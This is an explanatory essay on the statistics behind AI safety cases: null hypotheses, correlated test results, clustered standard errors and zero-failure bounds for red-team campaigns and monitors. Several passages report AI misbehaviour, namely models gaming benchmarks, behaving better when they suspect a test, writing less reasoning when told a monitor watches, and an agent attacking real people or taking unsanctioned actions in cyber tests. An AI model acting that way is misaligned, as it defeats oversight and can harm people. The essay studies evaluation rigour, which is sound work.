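# Statistical guarantees in AI safety cases when the test results are correlated

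## Safety cases and the statistical tests inside them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The evidence in a case for an AI model often consists of test results, such as benchmark scores, counts of failed attacks and monitors that raised no alert. Statistical theory can attach an error rate to a conclusion drawn from such results, but the familiar formulas assume that the results are independent. Results from a single model seldom are, because many of them share the same prompts, automated judge and testing conditions. Only some statistical guarantees hold when results are dependent,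 so the value of the numbers in a safety case depends on which guarantee supports them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add to the usual definition of a safety case that the argument must be defensible, meaning that a reviewer should be able to see where to challenge it. Several recent safety cases for AI make this easier by separating claims, arguments and evidence, a scheme that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out in detail in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

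A developer might claim that a model answers fewer than 2% of malicious requests harmfully, based on a test with 500 malicious requests and four harmful answers. The developer would then have to show that the 500 requests resemble those that real users will send, that whoever judged the answers can recognise harm, and that four in 500 is low enough to rule out a true rate of 2%. Only the last step is statistical, and it cannot make up for a gap in the others. Kaur (2026) explains why in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: a clean test limits the harm rate on the kind of prompt tested, but it places no limit on the harm rate in use without a further assumption linking test to deployment.

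AI developers rely on tests more than bridge or aircraft engineers do. Lee and colleagues describe classical engineering as a field where the same inputs produce the same outputs, and where a safety case can draw on design verification and formal proof. Developers of a large AI model discover its capabilities by testing it after training, so their reasoning depends less on deduction and more on statistical inference.

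Safety cases use several kinds of numerical evidence. The developer compares a metric, such as the share of harmful answers on a fixed set of prompts, with a threshold. A red team, meaning people or programs assigned to attack the model, provides counts of attempted and successful attacks. A monitor, which is a program that checks the model's behavior as it runs, provides a count of alerts, which may be zero.

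### One test taken apart

A null hypothesis is the statement that a test treats as true unless there is strong evidence against it. Suppose the developer's null hypothesis is the unwelcome possibility that the model's true rate of harmful answers is 2% or more. The p-value is the probability, calculated as if the null were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the lowest rate the null allows, the expected number of harmful answers in the 500 requests is ten. The probability of four or fewer is 0.028, which is the p-value if four are observed.

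Before the test, the developer fixes a significance level, written α and commonly set at 0.05, and rejects the null if the p-value is at most α. Here the developer rejects the null if there are four harmful answers or fewer, since five would give a p-value of 0.065. Rejecting a true null is a type I error. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% has a 2.8% chance of passing this test. Failing to reject a false null is a type II error, whose probability is written β, and 1 − β is the power of the test. A model with a true rate of 1%, half the permitted maximum, would fail the test 56% of the time.

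More data lowers both errors, but the amount needed can be large. Kaur calculated that a test using AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, has only 22.6% power to distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with half that rate. To reach 80% power, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

A confidence bound reverses the same calculation and gives the highest true rate that the data do not rule out. For four harmful answers in 500, the exact 95% upper bound is 1.8%, just below the 2% limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for regulators, instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, a very general result that does not take into account how rare the failures are. For the same data, its bound is 6.3%, which is too high to support the developer's claim. The paper acknowledges that such a cautious bound may drive developers to retrain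 or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

It also warns that there is always a probability α that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold. This α describes how often the procedure goes wrong over many repetitions, and should not be read as the chance that a particular certified model is unsafe. Similarly, the American Statistical Association said in its 2016 statement that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reproduces the statement's principles. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, reports that trained people also get this wrong.

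The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models to the 500-request test, 900 with a true rate of 2% and 100 with a true rate of 1%. The test certifies about 25 of the 900 and 44 of the 100. More than a third of the certificates are then false, although the test wrongly certifies only 2.8% of the unsafe models.

All of these figures assume independence. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both occur is then the product of their individual probabilities. If two unrelated requests each have a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer, both draw one 0.04% of the time. If the second request is a paraphrase that the model handles exactly like the first, both draw one 2% of the time, which is fifty times as often. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a formula that multiplies 500 such probabilities.

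### The direction of the null

The developer in the example started from an unsafe null, the hypothesis that the model fails a safety threshold. Rejecting this null certifies the claim of safety. The developer could instead have started from a safe null, the hypothesis that the system works as intended, in which case a rejection would have raised an alarm.

| | Unsafe null | Safe null |
|---|---|---|
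| Starting assumption | The model fails the threshold | The system works as intended |
| Rejection | Certifies safety | Raises an alarm |
| Type I error (α) | False certification | False alarm |
| Type II error (β) | A safe model goes uncertified | A real fault goes unnoticed |
| No rejection | No certificate | No alarm, and no certificate either |

Radiation protection already uses this distinction. Before a site that held radioactive material can return to ordinary use, surveyors must decide whether the remaining radioactivity is below the release criteria. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) allows two ways to set up this decision. In Scenario A, the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the criteria, so a low α protects the public from the release of a contaminated site. In Scenario B, the null is that the site meets the criteria, so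 a low α protects the owner from having to clean up a clean site, and the public's protection depends entirely on β. The manual therefore requires a further calculation after a Scenario B survey to confirm that the survey had enough power. Regulators worry that a site could pass because a poor survey failed to find contamination.

The 500 requests illustrate this worry. Under the safe null that the true rate is 2% or less, a test at the 5% level rejects only if 16 or more answers are harmful. Under the unsafe null, certification requires four or fewer. If there are five to 15 harmful answers, neither test rejects its null. A developer that starts from the safe null could therefore see 15 harmful answers, an observed rate of 3%, and truthfully report no statistically significant sign of a problem.

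Under a safe null, a smaller test makes an unsafe model more likely to pass, which rewards developers for testing less. With only 50 requests, the test does not reject the safe null when up to three answers are harmful, and a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 5% passes about 76% of the time. Under the unsafe null, 50 requests cannot certify the 2% limit even if every answer is harmless.

A non-significant result under a safe null therefore does not certify that the system is safe. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) gives biologists the general rule that conventional p-value analysis can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that a rule allowing people to infer the null from a non-significant result would have a high probability of type II error, because the test may have had little chance of detecting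 anything. Halsey recommends several remedies, including the equivalence test, which tries to reject the null hypothesis that an effect is large enough to matter. The unsafe null has the same form, with the safety threshold in place of the smallest effect that matters.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe null for language models as a true failure rate at or above a chosen tolerance. A type I error is then certifying an unreliable model, and a type II error is failing to certify a good one. The paper also accounts for mistakes by the language model that judges the answers, since most benchmark scores rely on such a judge. These mistakes shift the threshold. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model exactly at the 2% limit will then have 6.7% of its answers flagged (5% plus 2% of the 85-point difference),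 so the test has to show that the flagged rate is below 6.7%. The developer can only estimate the judge's error rates from a small hand-labelled sample, and the method tightens the cut-off further to allow for that uncertainty. It still assumes independent draws in both samples.

The safe null is still a sensible starting point for an alarm. A monitor that assumed an attack until proven otherwise would sound constantly, and people would soon ignore it. But a safety case should not present a silent alarm as proof that the system is safe. Silence means that the test failed to reject the null, and its value as evidence depends on how often the monitor would have caught a real fault.

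### Where practice stands

No developer yet claims to have the kind of safety case that a nuclear regulator would recognise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability adds complexity. The specific measures are mostly procedural. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, lists several, including monitoring with high recall (the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor catches), an automatic pause when staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, a dissenting report by someone from another team, and a veto for each senior reviewer.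 If the null hypothesis is that behaviour is safe, high recall means a low type II error rate, which is the error rate that matters for safety here.

Three days earlier, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had questioned whether there was much to verify yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more capable AI systems are to work against human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. She considers the companies' public claims too imprecise to confirm or refute, and would rather outside investigators produce and publish new evidence than audit those claims. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling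 case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that safety cases written today would rest on unprincipled judgement.

Error rates cannot settle these objections. If a model has learned to game a benchmark, a p-value of 0.028 on that benchmark does not show that the model is safe. Developers can address Cotra's complaint about imprecision by stating their null, threshold and counts so that others can check their claims, but few do. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and no disclosure that reported how the results depended on one another. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists missing risk thresholds and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical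 gaps in the national framework. Without a threshold, nobody can specify an unsafe null for a test to reject.

### A running example

We can compare the methods using a hypothetical example. A developer wants to release a model and has written a safety case with three sets of evidence. It has scored the model on 20 safety metrics, each with its own threshold and its own null hypothesis that the model is unsafe. Its red team has made 1,000 attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour, in 50 campaigns of 20 attempts each, with later attempts in a campaign building on earlier ones. Finally, 5 monitors have watched the model in operation. Suppose the results look as good as they could, with every score on the safe side of its threshold, every red-team attempt unsuccessful, and no alerts from any monitor.

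Correlated test results raise three questions for a safety case. The first is which procedures still keep the overall error rate at its stated level, since 20 metrics give 20 chances of a false certification and scores that share a judge or a set of prompts may be wrong together. The second is how low a success rate the red team's failed attempts establish, since the developer could count them as 1,000 trials, 50, or some number in between. The third is how much more evidence five monitors provide than one when none of them raises an alarm, since a fault that one monitor misses may escape the others for the same reason.

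## Kinds of dependence among results from one model

Sampling error is the difference between the rate a test measures and the true rate, and it would vary if the developer repeated the test on the same model with new prompts and newly sampled answers. Two results from one model are dependent if, over such repetitions, knowing the outcome of one changes the probabilities for the other. Five mechanisms can cause dependence in AI testing: clustering, shared data, a common cause, adaptivity and persistence over time. Each can occur without the others and needs a different remedy.

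### Five sources of dependence

Clustering occurs when test items come in related groups, called clusters. Ten paraphrases of one malicious request form a cluster, and so do ten answers to the same prompt. If the model refuses one paraphrase, it will probably refuse the others. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. It is 1 if outcomes in a cluster are always identical and 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters.

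Ignoring clusters of related questions makes a result look more precise than it is, by an amount that varies widely between benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) with and without allowing for clusters. Allowing for them made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

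Repeated verdicts from an automated judge on the same answer also form a cluster. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ among verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten verdicts therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, a loss known as a design effect. More verdicts added little because a judge that misreads an answer once tends to misread it every time. For one of the most consistent judges, going from ten verdicts to twenty added an estimated gain of less than a hundredth of an independent verdict.

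Two metrics share data when the developer calculates both from the same outputs. Suppose the developer draws 500 unrelated prompts and checks each answer for harmful content of any kind and for dangerous technical instructions. If 2% of answers are harmful and half of those contain dangerous instructions, the two measured rates have a correlation of 0.70, although the prompts form no clusters. A draw with many prompts that elicit dangerous instructions raises both rates. The developer can remove this correlation by drawing separate prompts for each metric.

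Results computed from the same data can also be negatively correlated. An answer that flatly refuses a request cannot also be harmful, so a batch with unusually many refusals will tend to have fewer harmful answers. Negative correlation matters because some standard multiple-testing procedures rely on positive regression dependence (PRDS), a formal kind of positive dependence.

A common cause is one factor that affects many results together, even when the results come from unrelated prompts and separate outputs. Examples are a shared judge and the harness, which is the software that runs the tests. A harness fault that cuts long answers short may remove harmful endings from the data for all 20 of the developer's metrics.

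Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. In the simplest version of their model, the average of J judges has an error variance of

Var(shared part) + Var(own part) / J.

If the shared part of the error has a variance of 1 and each judge's own part has a variance of 4, averaging five judges' scores gives a total variance of 1.8. A hundred judges reduce it to 1.04, and no number can bring it below 1. Disagreement among the judges reflects only their individual errors, so a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. High scores are equally consistent with good answers rated accurately and poor answers that every judge overrates.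 The developer needs an outside check, such as a program that can verify the answers exactly.

Adaptivity means a tester chooses each attempt after seeing the results of earlier ones. Suppose a red-teamer starts a new session for every attack, so the model has no record of earlier ones. The outcomes are independent if the red-teamer works through a fixed list of unrelated attacks. But if the red-teamer refines attacks that nearly worked and drops those the model flatly refused, the next attack's chance of success depends on earlier responses, because the red-teamer used them to choose it. This dependence would disappear if every available attack had the same chance of success whatever had happened before, but then adapting wouldn't help.

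Afrin and Shihab derive limits on how far a program can exploit a panel of judges by searching for answers they will overrate. These limits also apply to adaptive searches, which use earlier results to choose what to try next, but only if the judges' errors stay within the same bounds given everything the program has already seen. A search that finds a weakness in the judges and returns to it can break that condition.

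Persistence over time occurs when one underlying state affects a series of observations. If an intruder takes over an account, a monitor may raise an alert every minute until someone intervenes, so 60 alerts reflect a single incident. Similarly, if an attacker disables a monitor's data feed, 60 minutes without alerts reflect a single failure.

Unwanted behaviour by AI agents can cluster in the same way. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 test runs with seven models on simulated corporate networks. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about 18 runs. Differences among the models may explain some of the clustering, but an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action may well take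 another in the same run.

Real tests often combine several of these mechanisms. Each of the developer's 50 red-team campaigns is a cluster of 20 attempts, the attackers adapted within each campaign, and a single judge may have scored every attempt.

### Correlation across models and within one model

Benchmark scores correlate strongly with one another across models. An error rate for a safety test concerns one fixed model, so these correlations do not show that testing it on 20 metrics amounts to little more than repeating one test 20 times.

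Several recent studies have measured the shared factor behind benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting, that had scores on each of 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single weighted combination of the 12 scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure of 75% for 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Part of this shared factor reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at most things. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor.

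The figure depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The figure also depends on the statistical method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis, which some studies use to calculate these percentages, can include errors specific to one benchmark in its estimate of capability. A latent factor model has a separate term for those errors.

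None of these figures describes sampling errors for one model. To see why, write a model's measured score on a benchmark as its true score plus a sampling error. Across many models, the covariance between two benchmarks, which measures how far their scores move together, has two parts:

Cov(measured scores) = Cov(true scores) + Cov(sampling errors).

For one fixed model, the true scores are constants, so only the second part remains. If testing conditions are fixed and the developer draws fresh prompts independently for each benchmark and samples the answers separately, the sampling errors are independent by design. Similarly, pupils who do well in mathematics often do well in physics, but a pupil who happens to get easy mathematics questions is no more likely to get easy physics questions.

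Either kind of correlation can occur with almost none of the other. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, and sampling errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the first case below, each model's true score is the same on both metrics, and the developer tests the two metrics on separate prompts. In the second, the true scores on the two metrics are unrelated, but the developer calculates both metrics from the same outputs, which gives their sampling errors a correlation of 0.7.

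| | Same true scores, separate prompts | Unrelated true scores, same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of measured scores across models | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of sampling errors for one model | 0 | 0.70 |

A leaderboard would show the harmless kind of dependence but not the kind that affects the safety case. The developer with 20 metrics therefore should not use Zhu's 0.79 in a correction for multiple tests. The correction should instead depend on whether the metrics share prompts, outputs, a judge or other testing conditions.

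Miller's analysis shows a related effect when two models answer the same questions. Their scores correlate because the same questions tend to be hard for both, although the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's. This correlation helps a tester compare the models, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

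If safety scores shared a factor and so rose and fell together across models, a model that was unsafe on one of the 20 metrics would probably be unsafe on others, and some of the metrics might be redundant. The evidence for such a factor is much weaker for safety than for capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. One factor explains only 47% of the variation and fits the data poorly, while three explain 77%. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89, but both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, where strict refusal lowers a model's score.

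*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds too little structure in the results of AI agent tests to infer a shared safety factor. It also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. The correlation between two benchmarks was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18.

Benchmarks with similar labels may measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, rankings were more similar between benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, than between benchmarks on the same subject. Rankings on one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A developer could draw independent prompts for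 all 20 metrics and report valid error rates, but still measure the wrong property.

### Correlation and joint failure

A correlation describes a pair of results, but a safety case may depend on whether a whole group fails together. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of dangerous faults. The table shows three ways their failures could overlap, with the expected numbers for 1,000 faults.

| Tests that miss the fault | No triple misses | Independent tests | Shared blind spot |
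|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| Exactly one | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 10 |

In every column, any given pair of tests misses the same fault 1% of the time, exactly as two independent tests would. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero, and a developer who checked the tests two at a time would find no dependence. But the number of faults per 1,000 that all three tests miss is zero in the first column, one in the middle column and ten in the last. The last column could describe three tests that all overlook one rare type of fault and otherwise never fail together.

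Zero correlation between every pair of yes-or-no results guarantees independence when there are two results, but not when there are three or more. Positive correlations leave the rate of joint failure even more uncertain. If each pair of these tests had a correlation of one third, the chance that all three missed a fault could be anything from 0 to 4%. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 result by Chen showing that, for language models too, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail on the same item. The developer's five monitors form ten pairs, and even knowing all ten correlations exactly would not determine how often all five miss the same attack. That would require a model of their joint behaviour or direct measurements of joint failure.

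### The model's suspicion that it is being tested

A language model can sometimes recognise a test, and it may then behave differently. Whether the model treats a situation as a test is a common cause that can affect all three sets of evidence in the developer's safety case, since the same model answers the benchmark questions, responds to the red team and operates under the monitors.

Such suspicion is now common in at least some tests. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which can weaken the evidence the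 monitor relies on.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and a judge found strong enough evidence in 43% of the audit transcripts. For three other recent Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, the report gives little or no indication of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

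One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single unusual environment. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even without the extra line, so the 34% may not reflect how it would behave in real use.

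Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, so a developer cannot assume that suspicion always makes a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief cannot fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

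The statistical effect of suspicion depends on whether it varies. If it were present in some test sessions and absent in others, results from the same session would resemble one another, and the developer could treat sessions as clusters. If it is present in almost every run, it varies too little to produce much visible correlation, but it biases the results by shifting them all in the same direction.

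Suppose a model answers 3% of malicious requests harmfully in ordinary use, but only 1% when it detects signs of a test. Its rate in ordinary use exceeds the developer's 2% limit, so it should not receive a certificate. Yet if it detects such signs throughout the 500-request test described earlier, it will pass 44% of the time, although the stated limit on false certification is 5%. With 5,000 requests, it would pass almost every time, because the larger test gives a more precise estimate of the 1% rate, not of the 3% rate in ordinary use.

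Corrections for clustering widen the confidence interval to reflect extra variation in the results, but the interval still centres on about 1%. The developer cannot detect the missing two percentage points from the data, because it never observed the model without the suspicion.

To correct the bias, the developer needs evidence from outside the test about how much suspicion changes behaviour. If the developer could show that suspicion at most halves the rate of harmful answers, a limit of 2% in use would become 1% in testing. The developer could then certify the model only if at most one of the 500 answers were harmful, instead of at most four. If suspicion could cut the rate to a fifth, roughly the change that peralice saw in Fable 5.2, the limit in testing would be 0.4%, which a test of 500 requests could not establish even if every answer were harmless.

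## Effective sample size and what zero failures prove

The developer's red team made 1,000 attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour, and none succeeded. Reliability engineers would call this a zero-failure result, since a successful attack is a failure of the model. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would get through 1,000 of them without a failure about 90% of the time, so the result does not show that the true success rate is zero. It does set an upper limit on that rate, which could be as low as 0.30% or as high as 95%, depending on how many independent tests the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to.

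### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and suppose that all n attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 1,000 independent attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.30%. With any higher success rate, a run of 1,000 attempts with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time. If a developer certifies a model only when this bound is below the safety threshold, a model that fails the threshold therefore has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

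A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation becomes np = 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal *JAMA*. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many tests. A developer needs 149 independent attempts with no failures to establish a limit of 2%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

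The bound is fairly sensitive to a single bad result. One successful attack among the 1,000 would raise it from 0.30% to 0.47%.

### Clustered standard errors

Attempts within a campaign build on one another, so the developer cannot simply assume that n is 1,000. In AI evaluation, the standard way to allow for related results comes from Miller, who borrowed the clustered standard error from the social sciences. Write s(i,c) for the score of result i in cluster c, and s̄ for the average of all n scores. Then

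SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × the sum of (s(i,c) − s̄)(s(j,c) − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different results i and j from the same cluster. If two related results tend to fall on the same side of the average, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If results in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as one observation. The formula needs no theory of how results within a cluster influence one another, but it does assume that the clusters are independent.

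Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, a rate of 2%. The ordinary standard error would be 0.44 percentage points no matter how the successes were spread across campaigns. If four campaigns had five successes each, the clustered standard error would be 0.96 points. If all 20 successes came from one campaign, it would be 1.98 points, about as large as the rate.

The same reasoning applies when a tester samples several answers to each question. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then calculating the standard error across questions. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, even sampling unlimited answers to each question removes only two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

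Later work has refined the method for small samples. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated data in which each person wrote several texts, and found that formulas gave accurate intervals only when both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom were adjusted. Adjusting the degrees of freedom allows for the fact that a few clusters give only a rough estimate of how much clusters vary. The degrees of freedom are commonly set to one fewer than the number of clusters. A 95% interval then extends 2.01 standard errors either side of the average with 50 campaigns, close to the usual 1.96, and 2.78 with five.

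Anglin also found that the textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, can be badly wrong for rates near 0% or 100%. In the extreme case of zero failures, every score equals the average, so every term in Miller's formula is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, gives the same interval because none of the new samples contains a failure.

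The developer cannot estimate the intra-cluster correlation ρ from 1,000 failed attempts, because without any successes there is no way to tell whether successes would come in clusters. The developer has to take ρ from somewhere else, such as the same red team's results against an earlier model that it did break, and then argue that the figure applies to the current model.

### Two corrections for the same correlation

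Suppose the developer can justify ρ = 0.2. The quickest correction uses the design effect. The variance of a total of m results is the sum of their m variances and of the covariances between all m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If every result has the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the total has a variance

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be if the results were independent. With campaigns of 20 attempts, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Dividing 1,000 by 4.8 gives an effective sample size of 208, and the zero-failure bound for 208 independent attempts is 1.4%.

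Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects a variance, whereas the zero-failure formula gives the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur instead recommends the beta-binomial model, which gives each campaign its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with average p, and treats attempts within a campaign as independent once that probability is fixed. This describes a red team in which most campaigns make no progress and a few find a promising line of attack.

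A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the resulting correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For ρ = 0.2, a + b must equal 4, so a = 4p. The probability that all 20 attempts in a campaign fail is then

(1 − 4p/4) × (1 − 4p/5) × (1 − 4p/6) × … × (1 − 4p/23).

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones did. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. A failure makes the campaign look less promising, so the probability drops to 0.8p for the second attempt and, if the failures continue, to 0.17p by the twentieth. Together, the 20 attempts are equivalent to about 7.6 independent ones, so 50 campaigns are equivalent to about 380. Raising the product to the power of 50 and setting it equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of 0.79%.

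| Assumption | Equivalent number of independent attempts | 95% upper bound on success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts are independent | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.2 | 380 | 0.79% |
| Design effect, ρ = 0.2 | 208 | 1.4% |
| Each campaign counts as one trial | 50 | 5.8% |
| Any dependence among all attempts | 1 | 95% |

The two corrections for ρ = 0.2 differ because a clean record depends only on how often a campaign has at least one success, while the variance is more sensitive to campaigns with many successes. When successes are rare, the beta-binomial model implies that a campaign with any success has 2.6 on average. The design effect of 4.8, which is based on the variance, is roughly the same average with each campaign weighted by its number of successes, so a campaign with ten successes counts ten times as much as a campaign with one. Dividing the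 expected number of successes by 4.8 instead of 2.6 therefore underestimates how many campaigns would have shown a success.

However, the beta-binomial figure depends on an assumed pattern of clustering, which ρ alone does not determine. If successful campaigns all had about five successes, the bound at ρ = 0.2 would be about 1.5%. If they had either one success or all 20, it would be 0.36%. Every other pattern with the same correlation and independent campaigns gives a bound within this range. A developer with evidence for ρ but none about the pattern should therefore quote 1.5%, which happens to be close to the design-effect figure.

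The choice of statistical method can decide whether an AI system passes. With a safety threshold of 1%, the developer could certify the system using the beta-binomial model but not using the design effect.

### Counting whole campaigns

The 5.8% bound does not require an estimate of ρ. A campaign counts as successful if at least one of its attempts succeeds. If fifty campaigns are independent of one another and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of successful campaigns is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, however correlated the attempts within each campaign are. The same bound applies to the success rate per attempt, which cannot exceed the rate of successful campaigns.

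For some threats, the rate per campaign is also the more relevant figure, because a determined attacker will not stop after one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 0.30% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 5.8% of the time. Even the most favourable assumption in the table therefore leads to the same limit for a whole campaign. The assumptions about ρ only affect how the developer converts this limit into a rate per attempt.

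A red team that wants a tighter bound should run more campaigns, because longer ones add little. At ρ = 0.2, doubling a campaign from 20 attempts to 40 raises the equivalent number of independent attempts from 7.6 to 10.1 in the beta-binomial model. Under the design-effect correction, that number rises only from 4.2 to 4.5 and can never exceed 5, however long the campaign. Doubling the number of campaigns roughly halves the bound under either correction. The developer could also have divided its 1,000 attempts into 200 campaigns of five, which would have given an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of successful campaigns. But a five-step campaign is a weaker attack, and that bound would not apply to an attacker who takes 20 steps.

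All these figures assume that the campaigns are independent, but the same judge may have scored all 50, and the same harness may have run them. Suppose the developer assumes nothing about the dependence among its 1,000 attempts. The probability that all of them fail can't exceed 1 − p, because the first attempt must fail, which has probability 1 − p. It can equal 1 − p if a common cause makes every attempt turn out like the first. The upper bound on p is then 95%, the value at which 1 − p = 0.05.

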